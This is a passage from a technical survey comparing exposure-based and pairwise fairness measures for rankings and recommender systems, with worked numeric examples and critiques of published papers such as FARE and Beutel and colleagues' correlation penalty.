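Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019), in *FARE*, compare a system's ranking with a ranking they take to be correct. Their building block is the discordant pair, two items in the opposite order to the correct one. For a group G they define three errors:

- The rank equality error is the number of discordant cross-group pairs with G's item higher, divided by all cross-group pairs.
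- The rank calibration error is the number of discordant pairs with at least one item from G, divided by all pairs with at least one item from G.
- The rank parity error is the number of cross-group pairs with G's item higher, discordant or not, divided by all cross-group pairs.

A ranking meets each criterion when the groups have similar errors. The parity error is the win rate. "Calibration" here does not have its usual meaning, which concerns predicted probabilities.

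Their example has four colleges in the correct order 1, 2, 3, 4. Colleges 1 and 3 belong to one group, and colleges 2 and 4 to the other. The system produces 1, 4, 2, 3, so college 4 is wrongly above colleges 2 and 3:

| Error | Colleges 1 and 3 | Colleges 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank equality | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| Rank calibration | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Rank parity | 2/4 | 2/4 |

The ranking has perfect parity even though its only cross-group mistake favours the second group.

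Narasimhan and colleagues call the equality criterion analogous to their own pairwise equal opportunity, but the two can disagree because they use different denominators. Pairwise equal opportunity compares the groups' accuracy, which is the share of pairs ordered correctly among those where the group's item is better. A group's rank equality error is the share of all cross-group pairs in which its item is wrongly ranked higher. Suppose there are 100 cross-group pairs. The item from group A is better in 90 and the item from group B in 10, and the system orders 80% of each correctly. Pairwise equal opportunity holds, but 18 of the mistakes favour B and only 2 favour A, so the rank equality errors are 0.18 for B and 0.02 for A. Accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants to protect deserving items, because it measures the chance that such an item is ranked higher.

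Kuhlman and colleagues argue that fairness matters throughout a ranking. If a college's funding depends on its rank, a mistake near the bottom could force it to close. If a tournament uses ranks to match opponents, errors far down produce unequal contests. Kuhlman and colleagues regard Singh and Joachims's criteria, which involve clicks and document relevance, as specific to online search. For a shortlist, it is just as easy to argue that fairness matters mainly at the top, and *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* objects that pairwise measures often overlook how much more attention the top gets.

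A single score for a long list can also hide where the errors are. The FARE audit therefore slides a window down the ranking, computes each group's error inside the window, and averages the gap between the groups. On 100 people from a German credit dataset, with windows of 30, the parity gap between people under 25 and the rest was 0.25 in the original ranking. The FA\*IR algorithm, which enforces a minimum share in every prefix, reduced the parity gap to 0.03 but raised the rank equality gap from 0 to 0.27. Some increase was inevitable because the audit counts every departure from the original credit ranking as an error.

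Using windows partly undermines the aim of judging the whole list, because they compare only items that are fairly close together. If a hundred men all rank above a hundred women, most windows of 30 contain only one group and so have no cross-group pairs to measure.

### Measuring preferences with random pairs

Recommender systems rarely have a correct ranking to compare with, so they rely on clicks, which position bias distorts. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims correct for this bias with a method called FairPairs.

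FairPairs divides the results into pairs of neighbours and swaps each pair with a probability of one half. It counts a click on the lower result of a pair as a vote for that result over the one above, and ignores clicks on the upper result. Each result in a pair is the lower one equally often, so position affects the votes for both in the same way. No result moves more than one place, and users hardly notice the swaps.

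Beutel and colleagues need comparisons between any two candidates, including ones the system would rank far apart. On a small share of queries, they pick two candidates at random and show them at positions two and three, in random order. If the user clicks one of them, they record the pair, the click and the engagement that follows. They then check which of the two the ranking model scores higher. Because the pair and its order are random, the model's past decisions do not bias the result.

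Even when the order is random, some users click the upper item because of its position, which adds noise and pulls the measured preferences towards an even split. The method also can't measure how a user would have engaged with the item they did not click, so the definitions condition only on engagement with the clicked item. It tests only the last stage of the system. An earlier stage selects the candidates from the full catalogue, and Beutel and colleagues assume that this selection is in some sense fair. If it leaves out most of a group's good items, pairwise accuracy among the remaining items can still be equal across groups.

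### Training with a correlation penalty

Singh and Joachims's linear program needs to know each item's group when it builds the list. The Google team knew it for only a small percentage of items, so they changed the training of the model instead. Their method needs group labels only for the random pairs. For each pair it uses two numbers:

- the margin, which is the model's score for the clicked item minus its score for the other item
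- the group difference, which is +1 if the clicked item comes from the first group and the other item from the second, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both come from the same group

Training then minimises

usual prediction error + |correlation between margin and group difference|

If the model recognises clicked items by a wide margin when they come from the majority and by a narrow one when they come from the smaller group, the correlation is large and training pushes the two margins together. The researchers balance the pairs so that about half of the clicks fall in each group. For cross-group fairness they use only cross-group pairs. (The paper calls this restriction "intra-group" at one point, which must be a slip, since the group difference is always 0 within a group.)

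The penalty does not guarantee pairwise fairness, as Beutel and colleagues acknowledge. With only cross-group pairs, a correlation of zero means that the two groups have equal average margins, but accuracy depends on how often the margin is positive. If one group's margins are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, they average zero and three of the four pairs are ordered correctly. If the other group's margins are the same numbers with the signs reversed, they also average zero, but only one pair is ordered correctly.

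Narasimhan and colleagues object that the penalty has a fixed weight, so an operator cannot choose how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They instead maximise overall accuracy subject to a stated limit on the gaps between groups. Their training method produces a random mixture of scoring models that meets the limit on average, much as a probabilistic ranking meets an exposure rule.

Large recommenders often multiply the outputs of several models, which creates another difficulty. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give an example with four books, two by white authors and two by non-white authors:

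| | Non-white | Non-white | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Either prediction alone gives each group a win rate of one half, but their product ranks both white authors first. Wang and colleagues use this example to show that equal exposure can fail when models are combined, and it shows the same for statistical parity. The problem was milder in practice. On several datasets, including one from a large live recommender, training each model separately for fairness achieved most of the possible improvement in the whole system.

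### The 2019 production test

Beutel and colleagues tested the penalty on a large live recommender. They compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the rest. They used half of the random pairs for training and half for evaluation. They published only ratios, for confidentiality. An advantage of 35.6% means that the majority's accuracy was 1.356 times the subgroup's, for example 0.80 against 0.59.

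| Majority's advantage in accuracy | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-group | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Overall | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within-group | 14.9% | 16.7% |

The penalty targeted the cross-group gap and nearly closed it. Part of the change came from lower cross-group accuracy for majority items, which fell to about the level of accuracy in comparisons among majority items. The within-group gap hardly changed. Beutel and colleagues attribute it to the small size of the subgroup, which has similar items that are hard to tell apart. When they removed the most similar pairs, the original within-group gap disappeared.

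The original overall gap is smaller than both the within-group gap and the cross-group gap, probably because clicked majority items mostly compete with other majority items. Suppose the majority's accuracy is 0.70 within its group and 0.90 across groups, and the subgroup's is 0.61 and 0.66, which gives gaps close to the published ones. The majority's overall accuracy is then barely above 0.70, because so few of its comparisons are with the subgroup, and the subgroup's is between 0.61 and 0.66. The overall gap can therefore be as small as 6%, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have missed most of the problem.

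In most of the live tests, users' overall engagement did not change. That is good news for the operator but weak evidence about whether the new model made results worse for users, because a change affecting 0.2% of items could hardly shift the total. Overall engagement also doesn't measure how satisfied users were when the new model moved a subgroup item up.

The published gaps also pool all users. Each random pair yields at most one click per query, so the experiment cannot compare two groups of wanted items for the same user. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* that a group can do badly in pooled figures even when the system treats both groups alike for every user. This happens if the group's items mainly interest occasional users, whose tastes the system knows poorly. In a live recommender, wanted items from one group got less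 exposure than the other group's in the pooled data, but more after the researchers reweighted the data to match the users' characteristics.

### Why calibrated predictions are not enough

Beutel and colleagues prove that calibration within each group, where predictions come true at the stated rate, does not guarantee pairwise fairness. In their counterexample, a model predicts the average click rate of an item's group for every item. If the rates are 10% and 8%, the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet it ranks every item from the first group above every item from the second. Cross-group accuracy is 1 when the user wants the item from the first group and 0 when the user wants the item from the second. A similar example shows that equal squared error does not guarantee pairwise fairness either. With click rates of 60% and 40%, the mean squared error is 0.24 for both groups,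 but the model still ranks every item from the first group above every item from the second.

The six applicants closely match this counterexample. Their relevances are exact probabilities, so they are calibrated. Suppose employers judge each applicant independently. In a cross-group pair, an employer finds only the man relevant 17.8% of the time (0.81 × 0.22) and only the woman relevant 14.8% of the time (0.78 × 0.19). So when only one of the two is relevant, it is the woman 45% of the time, but the sorted list always ranks her lower.

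If "better" means more relevant on average, the same list has no discordant pairs, and both groups have rank equality errors of zero. Pairwise equal opportunity can't be computed, because no woman counts as better than any man. The list is therefore free of error if the label describes all employers together, but as one-sided as possible if it describes the employer who is looking.

The problem also arises with models trained on real data. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, independently proposed the cross-group accuracy under the name xAUC. They trained a model on ProPublica's records of criminal defendants to predict who would not reoffend. The scores were well calibrated for black and white defendants, and accuracy within each group was similar, at 0.737 and 0.701, but accuracy across groups depended on which group the defendant who did not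 reoffend belonged to. The probability that a black defendant who did not reoffend scored above a white defendant who did was 0.604. With the groups swapped, it was 0.813.

Kallus and Zhou nearly equalised the two figures, at 0.724 and 0.716, by transforming the scores of the disadvantaged group. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But they doubt that adjusting risk scores is the right response. A judge who reads a transformed score as a probability would be misled. They also note that calling the gap unfair when groups reoffend at different rates assumes that innocent people from either group should face the same risk of a wrong comparison.

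Beutel and colleagues found a similar conflict in their own system. Users clicked the subgroup's item less often than the majority's in most cross-group pairs, and the original model ranked subgroup items higher about as often as users clicked them. The penalty raised the subgroup's win rate well above that click rate. The paper calls the win rate "exposure", though it involves no position weights. A critic can fairly object that the corrected system ranks subgroup items higher more often than users' clicks warrant.

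A little algebra shows that this was no accident of their method. Let b be the share of cross-group clicks that go to the smaller group, and let a be the accuracy, equal for both groups. The smaller group's item is higher when the user wants it and the system is right, or when the user wants the other item and the system is wrong, so

win rate = b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a) = b + (1 − a) × (1 − 2b)

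When b is below one half and the system makes mistakes, the win rate exceeds b. With b = 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.7 for both groups, the smaller group wins 46% of the pairs and gets 40% of the clicks. With an accuracy of 0.9, it wins 42%. Keeping the win rate at 40% would require unequal accuracy, because the number of mistakes against the smaller group would have to equal the number in its favour. The smaller group has fewer wanted items, so their error rate would be 1.5 times that of the larger group's wanted items.

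An operator therefore has to choose between showing a less popular group in proportion to its clicks and giving the users who want its items an equally accurate ranking. Beutel and colleagues consider the extra placements acceptable, at least until better models reduce the conflict. In the example of the six applicants, if a site cannot tell one employer's taste from another's and treats the groups equally, it is correct about half of the time. The women would then rank higher in about 50% of the cross-group pairs, while employers prefer them in 45%.

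## When fair exposure implies fair comparisons, and when it does not

Exposure fairness and pairwise fairness are closely related, although *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* lists them as separate perspectives. An item that loses L comparisons with the rest of its list has L items above it, so its rank is 1 + L and its exposure in that list is v(1 + L). Whether equal exposure also makes comparisons fair depends on how v falls with rank and on which comparisons the pairwise rule counts.

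### Position weights that fall in equal steps

Suppose group A has n members, group B has m, and N is n + m. Let w be A's cross-group win rate. In any list, A's members lose n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to each other, because each pair has one loser whatever the order. They also lose (1 − w) × n × m comparisons to members of B. Adding 1 for each member and dividing by n gives A's average rank, and the same steps give B's:

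average rank of A = (n + 1)/2 + m × (1 − w)

average rank of B = (m + 1)/2 + n × w

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

average rank of A − average rank of B = N × (1/2 − w)

For the sorted list of applicants, the men's average rank is 2, the women's is 5, and the men's win rate is 1, so both sides equal −3.

Now suppose that the position weight falls by the same amount s at every rank. A group's exposure is then a constant minus s times its average rank, and

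Exposure(A) − Exposure(B) = s × N × (w − 1/2)

With such weights, two groups have equal exposure exactly when the cross-group win rate is one half. This holds even if the groups differ in size. It also holds for probabilistic rankings, because averaging over lists preserves each equation.

Pairwise statistical parity can therefore be written as a constraint in Singh and Joachims's form, f′Pg = h. If f is 1/n for members of A and −1/m for members of B, g(j) is the rank j, and h is 0, the constraint requires the two groups to have the same average rank. This holds for any position weights, because g does not depend on them.

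The language still cannot express a rule about one particular pair, because the matrix doesn't determine how often one item ranks above another. The matrix in the earlier table for A, B and C had two decompositions. A was above B for 70% of users under the first and 50% under the second, and above C for 60% under the first and 80% under the second. If A is one group and B and C are the other, the matrix does determine A's overall win rate, which is 65% under both decompositions.

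The two rules always agree only when the weights change by equal steps from rank to rank. Suppose a ranking satisfies both rules, but the step from rank 2 to rank 1 is larger than the step from rank 6 to rank 5. For some users, a woman moves up from rank 2 to rank 1, trading places with a man. For equally many users, a woman moves down from rank 5 to rank 6, also trading places with a man. The women gain as many comparisons as they lose, so their win rate stays at one half, but their exposure rises.

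### Logarithmic weights

With the usual weights, moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.37 to an item's exposure, and moving from rank 6 to rank 5 adds 0.03, about a twelfth as much. Either move wins the item one more pairwise comparison. Schumacher and colleagues call a measure "deep" if swapping neighbours near the top changes it more than swapping neighbours further down. They prove that the exposure measures are deep and that pairwise statistical parity is not.

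Exposure and win rate can differ enough to favour different groups. A group at ranks 1, 5 and 6 has an exposure of 0.581, compared with 0.521 for a group at ranks 2, 3 and 4. But the first group wins only three of the nine cross-group comparisons, all of them through its member at rank 1.

Showing employers different rankings can equalise exposure exactly and still leave the pairwise comparisons unequal. Suppose 84% of employers see three women (W) and three men (M) ranked W M M M W W, and the other 16% see M M M W W W. Both groups have an average exposure of 0.551, but the woman ranks above the man in only 28% of the comparisons. With two groups of three and equal exposure, that share can be anything from 28% to 72%.

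Even when the program also maximises usefulness, the demographic parity constraint does not fully determine how often each group wins the comparisons between men and women. For the six applicants, the bonus of 0.03 ties each man with the woman of the same rank in her group, so the best rankings put the first pair at ranks 1 and 2, the second at ranks 3 and 4, and the third at ranks 5 and 6. The order within each pair can vary as long as the groups' exposures are equal. Women always win three of the nine comparisons, men always win another three, and the order within the pairs decides the remaining three.

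At one extreme, the woman is ahead in both lower pairs for every employer but in the top pair for only 36% of employers, and the women's win rate is 0.60. At the other extreme, the man is ahead in both lower pairs for every employer, the woman is ahead in the top pair for 64%, and the women's win rate is 0.40. Both extremes give the groups equal exposure, and their rankings are equally useful. The software that solves the linear program determines which one the site shows.

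In the opposite experiment, the program follows only the win-rate rule, with g(j) = j, while usefulness is still measured with logarithmic weights. The program then ranks a man first for every employer. Half the employers see M M W W W M, and the other half see M W W W M M.

| Ranking | Women's win rate | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 0 | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.647 |
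| Win rate of one half | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.480 | 2.642 |
| Equal exposure | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.636 |
| Both rules | 0.50 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.636 |

Under the win-rate rule, the men have 30% more exposure than the women, which is the largest gap possible at a win rate of one half. The rule gives every place the same weight, although the top place matters far more to employers than the others. An optimiser therefore makes the changes the rule requires in the middle of the list, where they reduce the ranking's value to employers least. Here an operator can satisfy both rules with no further loss to employers by showing each of the two alternating lists to half of them.

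Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, also give a condition under which the two families agree, but it concerns the ranking instead of the weights. The condition is that a group's chance of holding a rank either never rises or never falls from the top of the list to the bottom. By their theorem, exposure and pairwise parity, along with several headcount measures, then reach their fairest values at the same point.

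A short argument shows why. Let p(j) be the chance that a woman is at rank j. If p(j) never rises on the way down and falls at least once, the women hold high ranks disproportionately often, so they have more exposure than the men and win more than half of the comparisons. If it never falls and rises at least once, they have less exposure and win less than half. Each kind of parity is therefore possible only if p(j) is the same at every rank, in which case both hold. (This is safer than the published derivation. Its exposure formula multiplies each position weight by the rank, so under the paper's own weights of 1/j, every item would have the same exposure.)

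An optimiser that is free to choose any ranking can optimise for one of these measures without optimising for the others, contrary to what Kuhlman and colleagues conclude. When the program maximises usefulness with the win rate fixed at one half, the chances of a woman at ranks 1 to 6 are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The theorem does not apply because these chances rise and then fall, and the exposures are unequal. The theorem's condition describes a steady bias, such as one that makes every woman's score a little too low, but a ranking built to meet a target need not satisfy it.

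They also propose a statistical test for the condition. It fits the closest steadily rising or falling curve to a group's observed share of each rank and checks whether the data differ significantly from it. They applied the test to weekly rankings of ten American football quarterbacks by about 90 experts, with the players grouped by conference, and the rankings passed in 10 of 15 weeks. A pass is only weak evidence that the condition holds, because it means the test found no clear departure from the curve.

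Their version of the pairwise measure for probabilistic rankings needs similar care because it counts a full win for the item with the better expected rank. If a man ranks above a woman for 51% of users in a two-item list, the measure counts a full win for him, although his win rate is 0.51.

### The pairwise version of exposure

Beutel and colleagues went further and gave the word "exposure" a pairwise definition:

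P(x is higher than x′ | x belongs to the group, x′ belongs to the other group, engagement z)

This is the cross-group win rate, calculated separately for each level of engagement after a click. A footnote calls it a "slight modification" of the exposure that Singh and Joachims define. That description is accurate if position weights fall in equal steps, because the difference in exposure is then a fixed multiple of w − 1/2, but not if the weights fall steeply at the top.

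The difference between fair exposure and fair comparisons matters most when a system ranks many more candidates than it shows. Suppose there are 50 men and 50 women, with men at ranks 1 to 25, women at ranks 26 to 75, and the other men at ranks 76 to 100. Every woman is below 25 men and above 25 men, so the women's win rate is exactly one half. If the system shows only the first 25 candidates, no employer sees a woman. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, attribute this kind of failure in pairwise measures to an implicit assumption that users visit every rank equally often. They weight pairs by visibility instead.

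The printed formula also seems to contain an error. It sets the engagement level for x′, the other group's item. Engagement is zero without a click, so any positive level would select only pairs in which the user clicked x′. That contradicts the accompanying description, in which the measure does not depend on what the user preferred.

### Pairwise accuracy and the rank-probability matrix

Unlike pairwise statistical parity, which counts every cross-group pair, pairwise equal opportunity counts only those in which one item is better, so it cannot be expressed in terms of the rank-probability matrix P.

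Four items are enough to prove it. Let a and b belong to one group and c and d to the other. Users want a and c and do not want b and d. The accuracy for the first group is the probability that a is above d, and the accuracy for the second is the probability that c is above b. Now compare two probabilistic rankings, each of which shows four lists with equal probability:

| | Lists | a above d | c above b |
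|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | a d c b, d c b a, c b a d, b a d c | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Second ranking | a d b c, d b c a, b c a d, c a d b | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In both rankings, the system makes the next list by moving the first item to the end. Every item therefore spends a quarter of the time at each rank, so all 16 entries of P are 1/4. Every item has an exposure of 0.64, and the two rankings are equally useful. However, the first ranking treats the groups equally, while the second ranking places the second group's wanted item correctly only a quarter of the time.

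The two rankings have the same P, so any rule of the form f′Pg = h holds for both or for neither, whatever the values of f, g and h. The same is true of any more complicated formula that uses only P. No exposure rule can distinguish the two rankings, because exposure under any position weights is computed from P.

The missing information is what *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) calls a pairwise marginal, the probability that one given item ranks above another. P fixes the sum of an item's pairwise marginals over all its opponents, since that sum is N minus the item's expected rank. The win rate depends only on these sums. Equal opportunity depends on the marginals for a–d and c–b but not on those for a–c and b–d, so changes in the omitted marginals can offset changes in the included ones and leave the sums the same. In the second ranking, b is above c three times as often as in the first, but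 a is above c and b is above d only half as often, so the group's total is unchanged.

Equal accuracy does not imply equal exposure either. If every user sees a c b d, both accuracies are 1, because both wanted items are above both unwanted ones. But the first group has 41% more exposure than the second, and a has an exposure of 1 while the equally wanted c has 0.63. The pairwise rule does not consider the order of two wanted items, so it allows a to come first every time.

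There are two ways to enforce equal opportunity on a probabilistic ranking. The first is to solve the linear program as usual and then search the decompositions of P for one with equal accuracy. This changes neither exposure nor usefulness, but a suitable decomposition may not exist. The second is to replace P with one variable for the probability of each complete list. Accuracy is linear in those variables, so the problem is still a linear program, but it has 720 variables for six items and 3.6 million for ten.

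### Which item is better?

The result of an accuracy measure also depends on where the label "better" comes from. Narasimhan and colleagues allow clicks, quality ratings or a known correct order, and treat the choice as part of the set-up. For the six applicants, the result depends entirely on this choice.

The sorted list makes no pairwise mistake if "better" means more relevant on average. If "better" means that an individual employer wants that applicant and not the other, pairwise accuracy is 1 for men and 0 for women. Beutel and colleagues compare their counterexample, in which calibrated scores produce the same result, to the problem Singh and Joachims describe.

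Mixing each man evenly with the woman of matching rank nearly removes the gap under the second meaning. Suppose that employers judge every applicant independently. For a given man of relevance u and woman of relevance t, an employer wants only the man with probability u × (1 − t) and only the woman with probability t × (1 − u). Weighting each of the nine pairs by these probabilities gives the following accuracies:

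| Ranking | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 1 | 0 |
| Equal exposure, with an even mixture in each pair | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Equal exposure, with women ahead in the lower pairs | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Equal exposure, with men ahead in the lower pairs | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Disparate impact constraint | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The last four rankings are almost equally useful to employers, so an operator has no reason to prefer the balanced one for its usefulness. The disparate impact constraint does particularly badly here, considering that it is the exposure rule most like equal opportunity. Its best ranking puts the first woman at the top for 63% of employers and then puts a man first in both lower pairs. Her exposure makes up for the other two women's lower exposure in the group's average, but the comparisons they lose still count in full.

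If average relevance decides which applicant is better, the even mixture looks bad. It ranks the less relevant applicant higher in half of the cross-group pairs, and the disadvantaged applicant is always a man. An auditor using this label would approve the sorted list and reject the mixture, while an auditor using the other label would do the opposite.

The click-based figures depend on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the relevances. Suppose instead that employers differ only in how demanding they are, so that anyone who wants a given applicant also wants every more relevant one. The first man still appeals to 82% of employers and the first woman to 79%, but every employer who wants her also wants him. The women's accuracy is then undefined, the sorted list has no errors under either label, and the even mixture wrongly ranks the woman higher in 35% of the cases where an employer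 wants only the man. The linear program returns the same ranking in both situations because its input is the same six relevances. To apply equal opportunity, an operator needs to know which employers want which applicants, and this cannot be determined from average relevance.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) defines fairness by the order of merit in a way that can be expressed with the matrix P. It assumes a probability distribution over the applicants' true merits. A ranking is φ-fair if, for every applicant and every k, the applicant's probability of being ranked in the top k is at least φ times the probability that their true merit is among the top k. The probability of being ranked in the top k is a sum of entries in one row of P, so each requirement is a linear inequality, with f equal to 1 only for that applicant and g equal to 1 only for the first k ranks. The requirements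 depend on the probability that one applicant is better than another, not on the size of the gap in merit, which the paper describes as an ordinal view of fairness.

Setting φ = 1 still doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose the site estimates a 0.55 probability that a particular man is better than a particular woman. With φ = 1, it must rank him first for 55% of employers and her first for 45%. If it draws the order independently of who is actually better, it is right 55% of the time when he is better and 45% of the time when she is. Equal accuracy requires ranking each of them first for half of employers. He then gets 50% instead of the 55% he is due, which lowers φ to 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. Click shares and equal accuracy conflict in a similar way in the Google system.

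### The average position of a clicked item

Beutel and colleagues prove that if a system satisfies overall pairwise fairness, the expected position of a clicked item is the same for both groups at every level of engagement.

The proof uses the same counting as before. In a list of N candidates with one clicked item, that item is above a share of the other N − 1 equal to its pairwise accuracy, so

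position = N − (N − 1) × accuracy

Equal average accuracy then gives equal average position. The published proof multiplies by N instead of N − 1, so with six candidates and an accuracy of 2/5 it gives a position of 3.6 instead of 4. This error does not affect the conclusion when all lists have the same length. In that case, equal average positions also imply equal average accuracy.

The theorem needs each list to contain only one clicked item. Pairwise accuracy compares clicked items only with unclicked ones, but a clicked item's position also depends on how many other clicked items are above it. Suppose users who want group A's items click one per list, and users who want group B's items click two. A perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 for both groups, but the clicked items from A are always at rank 1, while those from B are at ranks 1 and 2, averaging 1.5. The four-item example also shows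 that the condition matters. When a and c are both wanted, every item's expected position is 2.5 in both rankings, but overall accuracy is 1/2 for each group in the first ranking, and 5/8 and 3/8 in the second.

List length also matters. If clicked items from A come from lists of 11 candidates and clicked items from B from lists of 101, an accuracy of 0.9 for both groups gives A an average position of 2 and B an average position of 11. Average positions can differ even when both groups have the same mixture of short and long lists. Suppose half of each group's clicks come from each length. The system's accuracy for A is 1 in the short lists and 0.5 in the long ones, while its accuracy for B is 0.5 in the short lists and 1 in the long ones. Both groups have an average accuracy of 0.75, but A's average position is 26 and B's is 3.5. The theorem holds if all lists have the same length, or if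 both groups have the same mixture of lengths and equal accuracy at each length.

The experiment that supplies the accuracy figures picks two candidates at random from each list, so a given wanted item in a list of N candidates has a 2/N chance of being in the pair. A query with 10 candidates therefore contributes a recorded click about ten times as often as a query with 100. The measured accuracy gives most weight to short lists, while an average position depends heavily on long ones.

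Where the conditions hold, the theorem comes close to the disparate impact constraint. When relevance is binary, that constraint requires the relevant items of both groups to have equal average exposure. If position weights fall by the same amount at each position, their average exposures are equal exactly when their average positions are equal, so overall pairwise fairness amounts to disparate impact averaged over queries. The averaging is necessary because, in a single query with one relevant item, one group has no relevant items and the constraint divides by zero.

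With logarithmic weights, two groups can have the same pairwise accuracy but different exposure. Suppose there are six candidates, the wanted item from A is always at rank 3, and the wanted item from B is at rank 1 half of the time and at rank 5 the other half. Both have an average position of 3 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.6, but A's exposure is 0.50 and B's is 0.69. The weights fall steeply at first and then level off, so a group whose ranks vary more gets more exposure at the same average position. A group that the system sometimes serves very well and sometimes very badly therefore looks better under an exposure rule than under a pairwise one.

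The theorem also does not account for which items rank above the clicked item. In the earlier example, the clicked items A1 and B1 were both at rank 4, so they had equal exposure under any position weights, but their cross-group accuracies were 2/3 and 0. Cross-group equal opportunity is therefore a separate requirement from equal exposure for wanted items, even when every list has exactly one click.

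### Fairness in each query and fairness on average

Singh and Joachims solve a separate optimization program for each query, so every query has to satisfy the fairness rule. Narasimhan and colleagues define accuracy as a probability averaged over pairs from all queries, though the two items in each pair come from the same list. Beutel and colleagues pool their random pairs in the same way.

A ranking system can be fair on average while being unfair in every query. Suppose half the searches on a job site are for engineers and half are for accountants. The engineering list always has three men above three women, and the accounting list always has three women above three men. Over all searches, the two groups have equal exposure, and each has a win rate of one half. If employers want men and women equally often in both kinds of search, the pooled accuracy is also one half for each group. Both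 lists would fail if fairness were required in each query.

Whether that matters depends on who appears in the searches. The equity of attention that Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed also averages over queries, but it compensates the same person for attention missed earlier, while here the gains go to different people. A woman who applies only for engineering jobs is below every man in every list, and she gains nothing from the success of women accountants. Pooled fairness better suits a group such as a news source, which owns all of its articles and gains from any of them.

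Two groups can have equal exposure in every query but unequal exposure on average. Suppose a site shuffles two lists of job candidates, one with two men and one woman and the other with one man and five women. Within each list, men and women have equal average exposure. But the average position weight is 0.71 in the short list and 0.55 in the long one, and men are more common in the short list. Averaged over all appearances, men have 14% more exposure. An auditor could call this a disadvantage to women or simply the effect of stronger competition for one job, and the exposure figures do not distinguish between the two.

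Pooled accuracy can also differ between groups even when accuracy is equal within each kind of search. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time in one kind of search and 60% in the other, for men and women alike. If 80% of the comparisons where the relevant person is a man come from the first kind, and 80% of those where the relevant person is a woman come from the second, pooled accuracy is 84% for men and 66% for women. Prost, Packer and colleagues found this Simpson's paradox in a live recommender.

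Pooling also requires deciding how much each query counts. A search with 10 relevant and 190 irrelevant candidates contains 1,900 pairs in which one candidate is more relevant than the other, and a search with one relevant candidate out of ten contains 9. If every pair counts equally, the first search has over 200 times the influence of the second. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues instead calculate the measures for each query and average over queries, which gives both searches the same weight. The choice of average can change whether a system counts as fair.

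Averaging over queries helps in practice because a single query often contains too little information. Narasimhan and colleagues tried to apply the disparate impact constraint to a search for experts on 48 topics, with 200 candidates per topic and gender as the protected attribute. The linear program had no solution for most topics, so they had to allow a different amount of violation for each topic. A random shuffle always satisfies this constraint when both groups have some relevant candidates, so the most likely cause is that one group had no relevant candidates on those topics. Pooling the topics still allows a comparison, as long as each group has relevant candidates on at least one topic.

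## Measures and experiments that set the two side by side

The counterexamples so far each involved only a handful of items. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) compared exposure and pairwise measures on much longer rankings in *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*. They first had to decide what a pairwise measure represents. Exposure clearly benefits whoever supplies an item, because more views bring more clicks and sales, but the benefit of a good pairwise score is less obvious. Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner simply assume that errors are worth comparing between groups, and Beutel and colleagues borrow the idea from classification.

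### Pairwise errors as grievances

Fabris and colleagues interpret a discordant pair as a grievance. A producer resents every less relevant item ranked above their own, especially if many people see that item. Pairwise unfairness then means that one group's producers have more to resent than the other's.

The same pairs can also measure the effort that users waste on worse items before they reach a better one. In the list W M W M W M, every woman is slightly less relevant than every man, so the man at rank 2 has one grievance, the man at rank 4 has two and the man at rank 6 has three. If every employer read the whole list, both measures would total 6, but they differ under logarithmic position weights. The producers' dissatisfaction is then 4.39, with each pair weighted by the attention that the woman above receives, and the users' wasted effort is 2.56, with each pair weighted by the attention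 that the man below receives.

Fabris and colleagues develop the producers' perspective. They cite research that links sellers' loyalty to how they perceive a platform's quality, but in their own tests they did not ask any producers how they felt. Sellers also rarely know how relevant their competitors' items are, so "dissatisfaction" here means what a fully informed seller might feel.

### Four gaps in earlier measures

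The first gap is that a group's total can hide one badly treated item. Fabris and colleagues count each item's grievances and add them up by group. They write that lowering every item's count is guaranteed to help at the group level too, which isn't quite right, because an item can also have grievances against its own group. Suppose the correct order is a1, b, a2, a3, where b is the only member of group B. In the list a2, a3, a1, b, both a1 and b have two grievances, against a2 and a3. In the list b, a1, a2, a3, the only grievance is a1's against b. No item's count has risen, but group A now has a grievance against group B, which it didn't have before.

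The second gap is the one already described, that earlier measures treat all ranks alike.

Ties in relevance are the third gap. Two equally relevant items can't form a discordant pair, so a system can break every tie in favour of one group and still have a perfect score. Ties are common because ratings and relevance judgements usually come in a few fixed grades.

The last gap concerns the number by which a measure divides its count of errors. Suppose the correct order is A1, B, A2, A3, and the system shows A2, B, A1, A3. It makes one mistake against each group, since A1 is wrongly below B and B is wrongly below A2:

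| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against the group | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-group pairs in which its item is better | 1 | 2 |
| Share of those pairs that are wrong | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of all three cross-group pairs that are wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 |

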